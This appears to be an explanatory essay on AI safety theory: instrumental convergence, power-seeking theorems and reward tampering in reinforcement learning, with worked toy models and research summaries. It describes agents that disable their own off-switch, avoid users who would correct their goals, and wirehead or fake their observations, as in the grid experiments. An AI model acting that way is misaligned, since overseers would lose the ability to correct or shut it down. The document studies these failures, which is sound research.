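Chess programs are an example of agents with narrow models. Another commenter observed that chess and Go programs had become superhuman without anybody seeing one shut down other programs on the same computer to get more computing power. Somebody replied with a hypothetical in which AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, could learn to do roughly that. AlphaZero uses more memory as it explores a growing tree of possible moves. When a computer runs out of memory, the operating system kills a program, and not necessarily the one using the most. If it kills somebody else's program, AlphaZero can search further and evaluate positions better, so training may reinforce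 filling up the memory early in the game.

AlphaZero would never have represented the other programs, or even its own need for memory. The story depends on several details, such as a missing memory limit, and its author conceded that the benefit might look like noise to the original version of AlphaZero. The story still shows that training could produce behaviour that secures resources, even in an agent with no concept of them. An argument based on the agent's model covers only the behaviour that the agent plans.

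### The same robot in three models

Suppose that at each step a robot either twitches, which earns 1, or guards itself, which earns nothing. Until it guards itself, it has a 5% risk of breaking down permanently at each step. A single step of guarding immediately and permanently removes this risk.

**Model A** has no broken state, so the robot plans as if it will always get another turn. Constant twitching is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Guarding first delays the twitching by one turn and reduces its value to γ/(1 − γ). The difference is exactly 1 however farsighted the robot is, so it never chooses to guard. As a result, the physical robot twitches 20 times on average before it breaks.

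**Model B** has a broken state, in which the robot takes no more actions and earns nothing. The robot has a 95% chance of surviving each unguarded step, so constant twitching is now worth

1 + 0.95γ + (0.95γ)² + … = 1/(1 − 0.95γ),

while guarding first is still worth γ/(1 − γ).

| Plan | γ = 1/3 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, keep twitching | 1.5 | 100 |
| Model A, guard first | 0.5 | 99 |
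| Model B, keep twitching | 1.46 | 16.8 |
| Model B, guard first | 0.5 | 99 |

At γ = 1/3 the robot ignores the danger in both models. At γ = 0.99 it guards itself in model B, and the comparison isn't close. The two plans are equally good at γ ≈ 0.82, and above that guarding wins. (There's no advantage in twitching a few times before guarding, because a robot that is still working faces the same choice at every step.)

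For a risk p per step, the break-even point is

γ = 1/(1 + √p).

With γ = 0.99, the robot guards itself against any risk greater than about 1 in 10,000 per step. Now suppose an unguarded robot is certain to break after its next twitch. Then p = 1 and the break-even discount factor is 1/2, the same limit as for the utility function with weights (1/3)ᵗ. A robot with a discount factor below 1/2 won't give up a twitch to prevent the break.

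At γ = 0.99, the robot would still guard itself if that meant going up to 177 steps without twitching, provided it couldn't break in the meantime. The numbers are the same if the 5% is the chance that somebody switches the robot off and guarding means disabling the switch, so the robot disables the switch.

Model B uses the abstract reading throughout, so it doesn't refer to any memory cell, cable or arm. The robot still protects itself, because a broken robot gets no more turns to return an output. In the hardening example, the abstract agent was indifferent to a faulty memory cell, but that fault only spoiled the record of an output and didn't change the number of turns the agent got. The abstract reading therefore removes the reason to protect records and motors for their own sake, but it doesn't by itself remove self-protection. Self-protection also depends on the agent's horizon and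 on whether its model contains a state in which it can no longer act.

Even then, the broken state has to be worth less than a working one. The formula requires an action in the broken state too, so a modeller would usually add a dummy one such as "idle". Under the rule that rewards the first available action wherever twitching is impossible, "idle" would also earn 1. The robot would then lose nothing by breaking down, so constant twitching would again be worth 100 and guarding 99.

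The objector's question about how utility adds up matters for the same reason. If the robot maximises an undiscounted total, constant twitching earns 20, while the total from guarding has no upper limit. If it maximises its average reward over the steps when it is working, constant twitching gives the maximum of 1 however soon the robot breaks, and time spent guarding can only lower the average.

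**Model C** uses the physical reading, so the robot earns 1 whenever the arm moves, whatever causes the movement. Suppose it can spend one step connecting the arm to an external motor that never fails. The arm then moves at every later step, which is worth γ/(1 − γ), or 99 at γ = 0.99. Guarding itself is worth the same, so the robot is indifferent between staying in working order and making itself unnecessary. Once the motor is connected, the robot loses nothing if somebody switches it off. In model B the motor would be useless, because the robot earns nothing when the arm moves without the program's output, and the wasted step would reduce its expected discounted reward from 16.8 to 15.8.

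A robot that values a physical event can thus have less reason to protect itself than one that values its own formal outputs, though it has more reason to protect the arm. If people might unplug the external motor, or if the motor needed repairs, the robot would again have a reason to protect itself, because it could help keep the arm moving. If the utility function counts only the arm movements that the robot's own program causes, the external motor has no value, and the robot has to protect both its program and its cable.

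## Do most utility functions over actions favour keeping options open?

Instrumental convergence is a claim about a wide range of goals, so the robots in models A, B and C, each with a hand-picked utility function, can't settle it, whether or not they guard themselves. Testing it requires counting how many utility functions of a given kind give the agent a reason to keep its options open. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, worked out such counts and found that the answer depends on what the utility function takes as input. The tendency to stay in control is very strong for functions over observations, but it disappears for functions over actions and observations together.

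### Counting relabellings

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, explain the method with a stripped-down game of Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with a cherry or an apple. Suppose a utility function gives these three outcomes the values 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six possible orders:

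| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Going right is best in four of the six cases because there are two fruits and one ghost. Turner and Tadepalli call the full set of relabellings the utility function's orbit.

The same argument works for larger numbers. Suppose one first move leads only to death and another leaves n outcomes within reach. Take any utility function under which death is strictly best, and swap the value of death with the value of one of the n alternatives. This can be done in n ways, and each swap produces a different utility function under which survival is strictly best. So in every orbit,

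(relabellings that make survival strictly better) ≥ n × (relabellings that make death strictly better).

At least n/(n + 1) of the relabellings therefore make survival at least as good as death. The general theorem covers any two sets of options, as long as there are n swaps that reverse the choice, keep the utility function within the permitted set and never produce the same function twice. It holds for any starting utility function, including one written by someone who wants the agent to die.

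Earlier versions were narrower. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2021) proved that certain symmetries in an MDP are enough to make optimal policies tend to seek power. *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* lists what the first theorems assumed, including an optimal and infinitely farsighted agent and a reward drawn independently for each state. Turner and Tadepalli replace the optimality assumption with a requirement that the agent's way of deciding be "retargetable", which means that changing a parameter, such as the utility function, can redirect it from one set of options to the other. A procedure that picks the same option whatever the parameter isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to, for example, a device that twitches regardless of its goal.

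### Four pixels and four steps

In Turner's main example, an agent watches a black-and-white picture through a webcam and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips pixel 1 at the first step, it "dies", and the picture no longer changes, whatever the agent does afterwards. Any other first flip leaves the agent in full control. Turner's largest version has 10,000 pixels and 50 steps, but four pixels and four steps are enough to show how the count works. All four pixels start dark.

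Suppose first that the utility function scores observation histories, here the sequence of four pictures the agent sees. If the agent flips pixel 1, it can see only one sequence. If it flips pixel 2, it has three more flips with four choices each, and every flip is visible, so it can see any of 4³ = 64 sequences. Flipping pixel 2 is therefore at least as good as flipping pixel 1 under at least 64/65 of the relabellings, or 98.5%. If no two sequences have the same value, dying by flipping pixel 1 is better under exactly 1 in 65 relabellings. In Turner's largest version, the 64-to-1 ratio becomes 10¹⁹⁶ to 1.

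The argument also applies to a partial loss of control. Suppose flipping pixel 1 doesn't kill the agent but leaves it able to flip only pixels 1 and 2. It can then see 2³ = 8 sequences, compared with 64 under full control, so at least 8/9 of the relabellings make full control at least as good.

Now suppose that only the final state matters, meaning the last picture and whether the agent is alive. This holds for a reward on states if the agent stays in its final state forever and maximises its average reward. Death still leads to one outcome. In a 50-step version, Turner counts all 2⁴ = 16 pictures as outcomes of survival, which gives a bound of 16/17. But the agent has to flip exactly one pixel at every step, and each flip changes the number of lit pixels from odd to even or back. After 50 flips the number must be even, which is true of only 8 of the 16 pictures. The bound should therefore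 be 8/9, unless the agent can also skip a flip.

The four-step version gives the same number. After pixel 2 lights up, the agent has three flips left, which change either one or three pixels overall. There are four ways to pick one pixel and four ways to pick three, so the agent can reach 8 final pictures. Each of its 64 sequences ends in one of these 8 pictures, and a reward on final states gives the same value to sequences that end in the same picture. The tendency to survive is still there, but weaker. Whether the number is 8 or 16 doesn't affect Turner's broader point that rewards on states produce a much weaker tendency than utility functions over whole observation histories.

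Chess programs show a similar effect. Programmers gave a chess engine a random evaluation function, which scored the positions at the end of its search regardless of who was winning. Versions that searched deeper consistently beat shallower ones. They tended to choose moves that left their pieces more legal moves later, because a branch with more positions is more likely to contain one with a very high random score. A version that searched only one move ahead did not show this tendency.

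### When button presses count as outcomes

The utility function can instead score action-observation histories, which include the buttons the agent pressed as well as the pictures it saw. After flipping pixel 1, the agent can still press any of four buttons at each of the three remaining steps. These presses don't change the picture, but they produce different histories, so there are 64 histories after death and 64 after survival.

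The tendency disappears because each history that begins with button 1 can be paired with the one that begins with button 2 and continues with the same presses. For example, 1-3-2-4 goes with 2-3-2-4. Swapping the values within every pair turns a utility function that favours dying into one that favours surviving, and repeating the swap turns it back. Exactly as many relabellings therefore favour dying as favour surviving. Turner concludes that the best behaviour under a typical utility function of this kind looks like random twitching.

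An agent of this kind will still usually survive its first step, because three of the four buttons are safe. If no two histories have the same value, the best first press is safe in three quarters of the relabellings, as often as a random press would be. Turner and Tadepalli give a similar example from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a myopic agent chooses among five first actions by their immediate reward, which depends on both state and action. For every relabelling that makes it press "down", at least four make it press something else. This tendency comes only from the number of buttons, not from how much control each one leaves.

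The result also depends on the agent being able to press buttons after it dies. If "idle" is the only action available after death, there is one history after death and 64 after survival. The bound then goes back to 64/65, even though the utility function still takes actions as input.

| Input to the utility function | Outcomes after dying | Outcomes after surviving | Relabellings that make surviving at least as good as dying |
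|---|---|---|---|
| Observation history | 1 | 64 | At least 64/65 |
| Final state | 1 | 8 | At least 8/9 |
| Actions and observations, all buttons available after death | 64 | 64 | No tendency either way |
| Actions and observations, only "idle" after death | 1 | 64 | At least 64/65 |

This leaves two versions of the abstract reading. If the policy is a mathematical function, π(h) has a value for every history h, including those in which the machine has already been destroyed. A utility function that scores all these values gives no general reason to survive. If the utility function scores only the outputs that the machine survives to return, as in model B, destruction shortens the sequence and most relabellings favour survival.

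### Putting the log in the picture

Suppose a strip added to the bottom of the picture shows which button the agent last pressed. Every action-observation history now has its own observation history, so any utility function over action-observation histories can be rewritten as one over observation histories. The strip keeps changing after death, so there are 64 possible observation sequences whether the agent survives or dies, and the tendency to survive disappears. That tendency depends on how many different outcomes the agent can still reach after each first move, so a utility function over observations doesn't guarantee it, and one over actions doesn't rule it out.

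A modeller can add a full log of past actions to the state in any deterministic MDP that offers the same number of actions in every state. The possible futures then form a tree that branches equally everywhere, so no first move leaves more endings than another. Adding the log doesn't change how the rest of the world behaves. The theorems apply to a particular description of the environment, and anyone who uses them has to argue separately that the description leaves out only what the agent doesn't care about.

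The strip removes the tendency only because it keeps working after the agent dies. The memory cell of the physical reading is usually part of the agent's own machine, so nothing writes to it once the machine is off. If the utility function scores the sequence of values in the cell, a dead machine has one possible sequence and a working one has 64, so at least 64/65 of the relabellings again make survival at least as good. If a separate device records the presses and people can still press the dead machine's buttons, those recordings don't change the agent's own options.

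The case for survival is even stronger if only the cell's final value counts. Suppose the cell holds the number of the last button pressed, and stays at 1 if the agent dies. A surviving agent can finish on any of the four numbers, including 1, so surviving is at least as good as dying under every utility function, and strictly better unless 1 has the highest utility.

On the physical reading, a modeller also has to decide how finely to distinguish outcomes. Turner notes that if the laws of the environment are reversible and the agent observes everything, each sequence of actions leads to a different state of the world. A utility function over states is then much like one over sequences of actions. For example, pressing a key on a dead keypad might warm it slightly, and a utility function over the exact position of every molecule could value that outcome differently from not pressing it. Hardly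 anyone who talks about an AI valuing a memory cell means a function like this, but the strength of the tendency to keep options open depends on excluding such functions.

### When extra resources are useful

A different kind of theorem starts from a particular utility function and asks whether it gives the agent a use for more resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, divide the universe into regions. The agent's utility is the sum of its utilities for the final state of each region, and the resources it gathers in one region can be spent in another. Suppose the agent doesn't care at all what happens in one of the regions. Their main theorem says that every optimal strategy takes resources from that region if three conditions hold:

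- the agent can extract resources there without a lasting net cost, using only resources that its other plans leave free;
- these resources are enough to carry out some plan in the other regions;
- that plan achieves more utility than anything the agent could do without them.

They illustrate the model with a "Bit Universe", in which each bit is 0, 1 or X (disorder). Burning a 0 or a 1 releases one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. Changing a 0 to a 1 uses one unit. Suppose the agent wants as many 1s as possible in a region that now reads 1, 0, 0. Using only that region, it can burn one 0 and spend the energy changing the other to a 1, which leaves two 1s. If a second region that it doesn't care about contains two ordered bits, it can burn those instead and finish with three 1s. Every optimal strategy therefore uses the second region. A follow-up theorem shows that slight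 concern for the second region doesn't protect it. In this example, the agent would still exploit that region if the difference between the region's best and worst possible states were worth less than one bit to the agent.

The third condition carries most of the weight. If the first region already reads 1, 1, 1, more energy can't improve it. The agent may still burn the bits in the other region, since doing so costs it nothing, but it has no reason to. The twitching robot is in this position if every output is already available to it at every step, because no amount of energy can then improve its score. Energy becomes useful if it buys the robot more turns. On the physical reading, energy is also useful when the robot needs it to harden its memory cell. (The theorem itself doesn't cover a cell that flips at random, because the model has no chance events, but the reasoning is the same.)

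Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent stands outside its environment, which makes self-preservation awkward to model. They suggest that the agent could lose every action that has an effect if some region enters a certain state. Death works the same way in the pixel example. Their utility function depends only on final states, so the remaining ineffective actions don't count as separate outcomes.

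### Chance and the limits of "power"

Random events make the swapping argument harder to apply. Suppose that, whatever the agent does afterwards, one move leads to one of three outcomes with equal probability and another leads to one of two with equal probability. Relabelling the outcomes can't turn a three-way draw into a two-way draw, so you can't make the swap.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, handles chance by comparing sets of lotteries, where a lottery gives a probability to each outcome. He considers an agent with a random utility function and assumes that swapping values between outcomes doesn't change how likely a utility function is, that no range of utility functions has probability zero, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. The first assumption lets him turn a count of relabellings into a probability. In the pixel example, such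 an agent has at most a 1 in 65 chance of strictly preferring death if it cares about observation histories.

On one of Tarsney's definitions, an option gives an agent more power than another if it makes all the same lotteries available and at least one more. He proves that a random agent that breaks ties at random is more likely than not to choose the option that gives it more power. If the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent chooses that option with probability 1. Tarsney argues that survival often meets this stricter condition, because a living agent could get the same lottery as a dead one by doing nothing. This argument requires treating "dead" and "alive but doing nothing" as the same outcome, which a utility function over actions need not do.

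Many options can't be ranked at all. Suppose there are ten outcomes, and the agent can choose between two powers:

- It can rule out one outcome, which leaves the other nine equally likely.
- It can raise one outcome's probability to 3/12, which leaves the other nine at 1/12 each.

An agent that is happy with any outcome but one gets an expected utility of 1 by ruling that outcome out, and 11/12 by raising the chance of another. An agent that likes only one outcome gets 1/9 by ruling out a different one, and 1/4 by raising the chance of its favourite. Which power a random agent prefers depends on whether such agents are mostly easy or hard to please, which Tarsney's assumptions don't determine. He shows that no complete ranking of options by power can predict the choices of every kind of random agent. Predictions based on power are more informative when an agent has a good chance of gaining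 nearly absolute power, which would let it bring about almost any outcome with near certainty.

Tarsney leaves preferences about one's own actions largely open. An agent might dislike seizing power so much that no benefit could persuade it to do so, so he no longer expects any choice to be certain. But if we know nothing about the agent, it is as likely to enjoy seizing power as to dislike it, and he thinks a weaker tendency to seek power may remain. This seems right for an agent that also cares about outcomes. But Turner's count shows that the tendency may disappear entirely if the agent has arbitrary preferences over complete action-observation histories.

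### Sia and the choice to wait

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks what we could predict about Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires we don't know. He mostly assumes that outcomes include which choice she made. If Sia wants to calculate digits of π, she may also care about not taking a break to rearrange humanity's atoms, and we shouldn't assume that she doesn't. If her desires are random, they are equally likely to favour either act in a one-off choice between any two, whatever the acts would bring about.

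A bias appears when Sia makes several choices in a row. Suppose she is offered a different prize on each of ten days and can take it or wait. Taking a prize ends the game, and she must take the tenth if she gets that far. If the ten values are independent draws from the same distribution, the first prize has only a one-in-ten chance of being her favourite, so she waits on the first day nine times out of ten. She tends to keep her options open even though the outcomes record her choices, because taking a prize leaves her with no more choices to record. If she kept pressing buttons after taking a prize, and those presses counted as part of the outcome, the bias could disappear, as it does in the pixel example.

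A bias towards more choices need not favour survival. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Only one of her plans begins with the safe option, so she is much more likely to start by playing Russian roulette.

Gallow also finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance and, in many decisions, a bias towards preserving the agent's present desires. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or better cognitive abilities. He adds that an act can be more likely than each of its alternatives and still be unlikely, and concludes that these biases give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad examines whether the formal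 results make an existential risk from AI more likely. Tarsney describes Thorstad's verdict as negative.

### Are real goals anything like random ones?

All these results give equal weight to every relabelling, or draw the agent's goals from a distribution that treats outcomes alike. Designers don't choose an AI system's goals that way. In the four-pixel example, a typical relabelling gives unrelated values to two sequences of pictures that differ in a single pixel, and no designer would want such a utility function. Gallow accepts that training Sia for a task might make her more likely to desire that task than anything else, but sets the worry aside to see what would follow without it. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real systems will be random, or close to it. They might predictably make power unattractive.

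Giving simpler utility functions more weight would make the count more realistic, but this argument would then no longer show that they favour survival. A relabelled function is the original plus an instruction to swap two values, and specifying one of 64 swaps takes 6 bits. If every extra bit halves a function's weight, each of the 64 new functions has at most about 1/64 of the original's weight, and together they have about as much weight as the original alone. The bound therefore falls from 64:1 to roughly 1:1, or lower once you include the bits needed to describe the environment. Simple utility functions may still favour survival for other reasons.

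A preference for simplicity probably makes less difference for utility functions over action-observation histories. Turner points out that for every button and every step, there is a short function that assigns 1 to pressing that button at that step and 0 otherwise. None of these functions gives a special reason to avoid the button that ends control.

Turner has since criticised how he once used the theorems. In a May 2023 note on the earlier post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, he stands by its narrow technical claims but calls it "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do. He and Tadepalli had already warned that a reward changes a neural network during training but doesn't ensure that the trained network will try to maximise it in new situations. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for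 trained agents* (2023) applies their theorem to trained agents, with relabelled rewards that depend only on the state.

If a trained system plans with its own utility function, the inputs to that function matter, rather than the inputs to the reward used in training. A reward on states could produce an agent whose utility depends on which actions it takes, and a reward on actions could produce one whose utility depends only on their results.

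## What changes when the agent can alter its own hardware?

The can-collecting robot earns a reward of 1 for each can. On paper this rule is a mathematical function R. In the robot, a program computes R and writes the result to a register, where the learning algorithm reads it. The function, the program and the register normally agree. If the robot can alter its own circuits they may not, and "maximise R" can then mean three things:

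| What the robot maximises | What it may do if it can edit its own memory |
|---|---|
| The value of the mathematical function | Collect cans |
| The output of the program that computes the function | Rewrite the program so that it always returns a high number |
| The number in the register | Write a high number there directly |

Editing the robot's memory doesn't change the value that R assigns to a world with an empty bin. The robot can raise the program's output and the register's value without collecting anything, because the program and the register are parts of the world, like the cell in the memory-hardening example. The abstract reading works a little differently for rewards than for actions. A program determines its formal output just by running, but R depends on how many cans are in the bin, so a robot that maximises the mathematical function has to act on the world.

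A learning algorithm adjusts the policy in response to the number in the register and doesn't install any of these goals directly. One policy may get a high number by collecting cans, another by rewriting the program, and a third by making a single transistor misfire. If the numbers are equal, the algorithm treats these policies the same. Which policy training produces then depends on how easy each one is to find and on what sort of policy the algorithm is biased towards.

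A very thorough policy search should end in tampering, because setting the register directly can produce a higher number than collecting cans ever could. But most algorithms reinforce only what the policy has done, so a robot that has never touched its register gets no signal about what would happen if it did. Similarly, a person can know that an addictive drug would give them intense pleasure and still not want it, though a few doses might change that.

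### Gaming, tampering and wireheading

*Clarifying wireheading terminology* separates four kinds of failure that people often lump together:

- **Specification gaming.** Every part works as built, but the agent gets a high reward in a way that the designers didn't intend. The robot might tip cans out of the bin and collect them again.
- **Input tampering.** The agent makes the reward function see what it would see if things had gone well, for example by taping a photo of a can to the camera.
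- **Function tampering.** The agent changes the reward function.
- **Wireheading.** The agent interferes with the reward signal on its way to the learning algorithm, for example by setting the register.

Function tampering and wireheading require an embedded agent, because in the standard model the agent can't alter the reward function or its output. Specification gaming can happen without embedding, and so can input tampering, wherever the reward function receives information about only part of the environment.

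*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines "wireheading" differently, as any manipulation of the measurement process, including what the reward function observes, and classes it as a kind of reward hacking. The paper still separates wireheading from ordinary reward hacking because a more careful specification helps against the latter, while wireheading calls for a different architecture. This seems right, since even a perfect description of the task doesn't help a learning algorithm that reads its reward from a register the agent has overwritten.

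### Three paths from action to reward

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse tampering with causal influence diagrams. These are graphs with a node for each decision, each reward and each relevant fact about the world, and arrows for causal influence. An instrumental incentive to cause an event needs a path of arrows that starts at one of the agent's actions, passes through the event and ends at a reward. In their models there are three such paths:

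- action → state of the world → reward;
- action → reward function → reward;
- action → link between world and observation → observation → reward.

The designer wants the agent to use only the first path, which goes through the task. The second path is function tampering, in which Everitt and colleagues include changes to the program's output, and the third is input tampering. If a path is missing, the agent can't have the corresponding incentive. But a path can exist without the incentive, because an arrow only means that one thing *can* affect another. For example, an agent whose reward function already gives every state the maximum reward has no reason to change it.

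Their running example is a small grid on which the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two stored numbers, one for rocks and one for diamonds, set the reward for each stone in the goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function starts out wrong, with +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. If the agent passes the user's tile, the user corrects both numbers. There is also a tile for each number, and stepping on it switches the number between −1 and +1. Everitt and colleagues work out the best policy for several designs:

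| Design | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Maximises the reward it will observe | Sets both numbers to +1, then collects rocks and diamonds |
| Plans with its current reward function and foresees how a change would affect its later choices | Avoids the user and both number tiles, then collects rocks |
| Plans with its current reward function and ignores how a change would affect its later choices | Makes no detour around the user, so the user corrects it, then collects diamonds |
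| Tries to learn what the user intends | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

### Planning with the current reward function

Let θₜ be the stored numbers at time t. A standard agent planning at time k maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; θₜ) over later steps, so it judges each future state by the reward function in place at that time. The second and third designs in the table maximise the sum of R(Sₜ; θₖ), so they judge every future state by the current function. Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite any part of themselves.

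Suppose one rock and one diamond lie in the goal area. After tampering, the register shows 2 at every step. The original function assigns this arrangement 1 − 1 = 0, so an agent that plans with the original function gains nothing by tampering. In effect, the agent's target is the mathematical function, and the program is only a copy of it.

The agent may still have a reason to *protect* the stored numbers. If the user changes them, the agent will follow the new function and start clearing rocks out of the goal area. An agent that foresees this avoids the user. This is Omohundro's argument that agents will preserve their utility functions. Avoiding the user makes the agent harder to correct.

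An agent of the third design avoids the problem by planning as if it will always use its current function. It has no reason to prevent a correction, but it has no reason to prevent an accident either, so it would take no precautions against a fault that could change its goal. Which design is better depends on whether the designers worry more about faults or about an agent that resists correction. Everitt and colleagues cite work suggesting that designers may make this choice unintentionally when they pick a learning algorithm, because some variants of SARSA may naturally take future changes into account, while Q-learning may naturally ignore them.

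These results assume that the stored function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents can read the function, an agent may change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The results also assume that the reward depends on the state of the world and not on the stored numbers themselves. This assumption can fail on the physical reading. If the current function assigns a high value to a particular register holding a large number, an agent that plans with that function has a strong reason to write a large number there.

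Commenters on *Clarifying wireheading terminology* debated the same point. One argued that having the agent predict the results of each plan and judge them with its current values would by itself fix all three kinds of interference. A cleaning robot built this way wouldn't break its camera, because it would predict that less rubbish would get picked up. Another commenter replied that this depends on what the current values are. If a designer took the robot's initial values from the language model GPT-3, the robot might give a high rating to the plan "type this command into the terminal and then you will feel amazingly good". The first commenter then narrowed the claim to agents whose values are a function of the hidden variables in their model of the world, such as the amount of rubbish.

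Designs that learn what the user intends have a different weakness. Such an agent can gain by getting more information, so it might interrogate the user by force. It can't gain by corrupting the user's messages, since that would only make them less informative. It also relies on the designer's assumptions about how messages relate to intentions, and if these are wrong, it may ignore a correction it should accept.

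### Rewarding the whole history

Planning with the current function doesn't stop the agent from feeding that function false inputs. In a second version of the grid, the agent and its reward function have access to only four nearby tiles, and the reward counts the diamonds visible in the goal area. The agent can add a fake diamond to its view by visiting a special tile. A standard agent covers all four visible tiles with fake diamonds and then walks to the goal area. The reward function hasn't changed, so the current and future functions both give this plan a high reward.

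(The agent uses the same view to find its way, which gives it some reason to keep the lens clear. If the reward function has a camera of its own, that reason disappears and tampering becomes more attractive.)

A reward that takes the history of actions and observations as input can solve this problem. Because the history includes the agent's visit to the special tile, the reward can be zero from then on. In the grid, it could be positive only if the agent steps up, steps right and then stops, which is the best way to deliver the diamond. Everitt and colleagues conclude that if some deterministic policy reliably does the task, some reward on histories makes doing the task optimal. Leike and colleagues used this construction as an existence proof. Anyone who could write down this reward could more easily program the policy directly, so a useful version has to detect success without prescribing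 every step.

Basing reward on the agent's record of conduct doesn't prevent tampering once the agent can replace the reward function. Suppose the original function gives 1 per step for an unbroken record of good conduct and 0 forever after a violation, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. Good conduct is then worth a total of 10. If the agent spends its first step installing a function that gives 10 per step no matter what, it gets 0 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 90, because the original function is no longer running to penalize the violation. If the agent instead evaluates plans with its current function, replacing that function scores 0. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest combining rewards based on the agent's record with planning that uses the current function.

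The construction also assumes that the reward function receives the agent's actual actions. In a physical machine, the history is a log. An agent that could edit the log before the reward program read it would again be tampering with an input, and the penalty would apply only to violations that stayed in the log.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's thought experiment gives an agent complete control over its observations. At each step the agent picks an ordinary action and a function d, the delusion box, which turns the observation the environment sends into the one the agent receives. Choosing a d that always outputs the maximum reward is a formal version of wireheading.

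Hibbard sets out their argument for an agent that maximises observed reward. The maximum reward is 1. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and let r < 1 be the agent's average reward if the box exists and the agent doesn't use it.

- Using the box is worth at least P per step.
- Not using the box is worth at most rP + (1 − P).

Using the box is therefore better whenever P > 1/(2 − r). That threshold is two thirds for an agent that otherwise averages 0.5, and about 91% for one that averages 0.9. If the box exists, the agent can become almost certain of it by exploring. Ring and Orseau argue that agents with a goal defined over observations would also use the box, and so would agents that try to predict their next observation, because a constant picture is easy to predict. Knowledge-seeking agents, which value surprising histories, would not use it consistently.

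Hibbard replies with an agent whose utility depends on something it never observes. Its environment has three on/off variables, s, r and v, and at every step they change as follows:

- the new s is on if exactly one of the old r and v was on, except that with probability 1% it comes out the other way;
- the new r is the old s;
- the new v is the old r.

The agent sees s and v but not r, and earns 1 whenever its guess about r is correct. It can also overwrite what it sees with any values it likes, which is its delusion box. After a training period it has very probably learned these rules, and it then computes utility from its model:

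u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u(h, z), summed over z

Here q is the learned model, h is the history, and z is a possible sequence of hidden states. The agent leaves the box alone because it does best when it is nearly certain about r. As long as it watches s, it knows the next r exactly. If it blinds itself, it can predict r from its last observation for a while, but each step brings a 1% chance of a flip it can't see, so its guesses gradually fall towards 50% accuracy.

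Hibbard's argument depends on the 1%, because in a fully predictable environment the agent would learn the rules once and have no further reason to keep its observations accurate. The designer also has to describe the valued quantity before the agent has a model, and hope that the description later matches something in that model. In the example, the description is "the variable that is not observed". For a real agent, it might be the health of a particular person, which is much harder to specify.

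### Beliefs are stored in memory too

Everitt and colleagues examine a version of Hibbard's proposal in which the reward function takes the agent's beliefs as input. These beliefs are encoded as numbers, and updating the agent's model can change the encoding. For example, "90% sure that the room is clean" might be (0.9, 0.1) in the old model and (0.1, 0.9) in the new one. A reward function written for the old encoding would then reward the opposite of what it used to. An agent that foresees this may resist updates to its model, just as it may resist updates to its reward function.

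Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, raise the more direct worry that an agent could tamper with its own beliefs. If a cleaning robot earns reward for believing that a room is tidy, it could overwrite the memory address that stores this belief, or replace the subroutine that updates its beliefs.

Whether it would do so depends on what its utility function applies to. If the robot considers editing the address, its present model predicts a dirty room and a memory that describes a clean one. The edit is worthless if the utility function applies to the predicted room, but ideal if it applies to the predicted contents of the memory. This is the same distinction as the one between the mathematical function and the register, applied to a belief instead of a reward.

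### Tampering in simulated grids

Majha and colleagues tested some of these predictions with AIXIjs, a simulator that runs a simplified, computable version of AIXI on square grids. Their grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 20 × 20. The agent looks for a dispenser that pays a large reward with some probability, and pays small costs for moving and larger ones for hitting walls. One blue tile lets it tamper. In different versions, stepping on this tile:

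- replaces the reward signal with the largest whole number that the programming language handles safely, about 10¹⁶;
- changes the reward function so that every state pays the maximum;
- replaces all later observations with pictures of reward dispensers;
- changes the process that produces observations, with the same effect.

The agent went to the blue tile in all four versions. Agents with little computing power sometimes missed the opportunity, but those that planned far enough ahead took it consistently. The results are demonstrations without success rates, and the tile makes tampering about as easy as it could be, but they confirm that an agent maximising observed reward treats the tile as a very good dispenser.

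### Pushing the reward around

Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, built a three-dimensional simulator in which the reward register is an object the agent can pick up. It consists of two blocks, and the distance between them along one axis is the number the agent receives. Moving one block spoils the next reading, while moving the other spoils every later reading as well. The agent has no other source of reward. The true reward function is used only for evaluation, and the agent never sees it. In a post about the project, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues say that the remark "but the agent maximized its given reward function" usually assumes the wrong framing.

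*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) used this simulator to test a training method. A supervisor scores how good an action is, including its long-term effects, and the agent maximises only the score for the present step (γ = 0). The agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to score the other, the "query", and training adjusts only the probability of the query.

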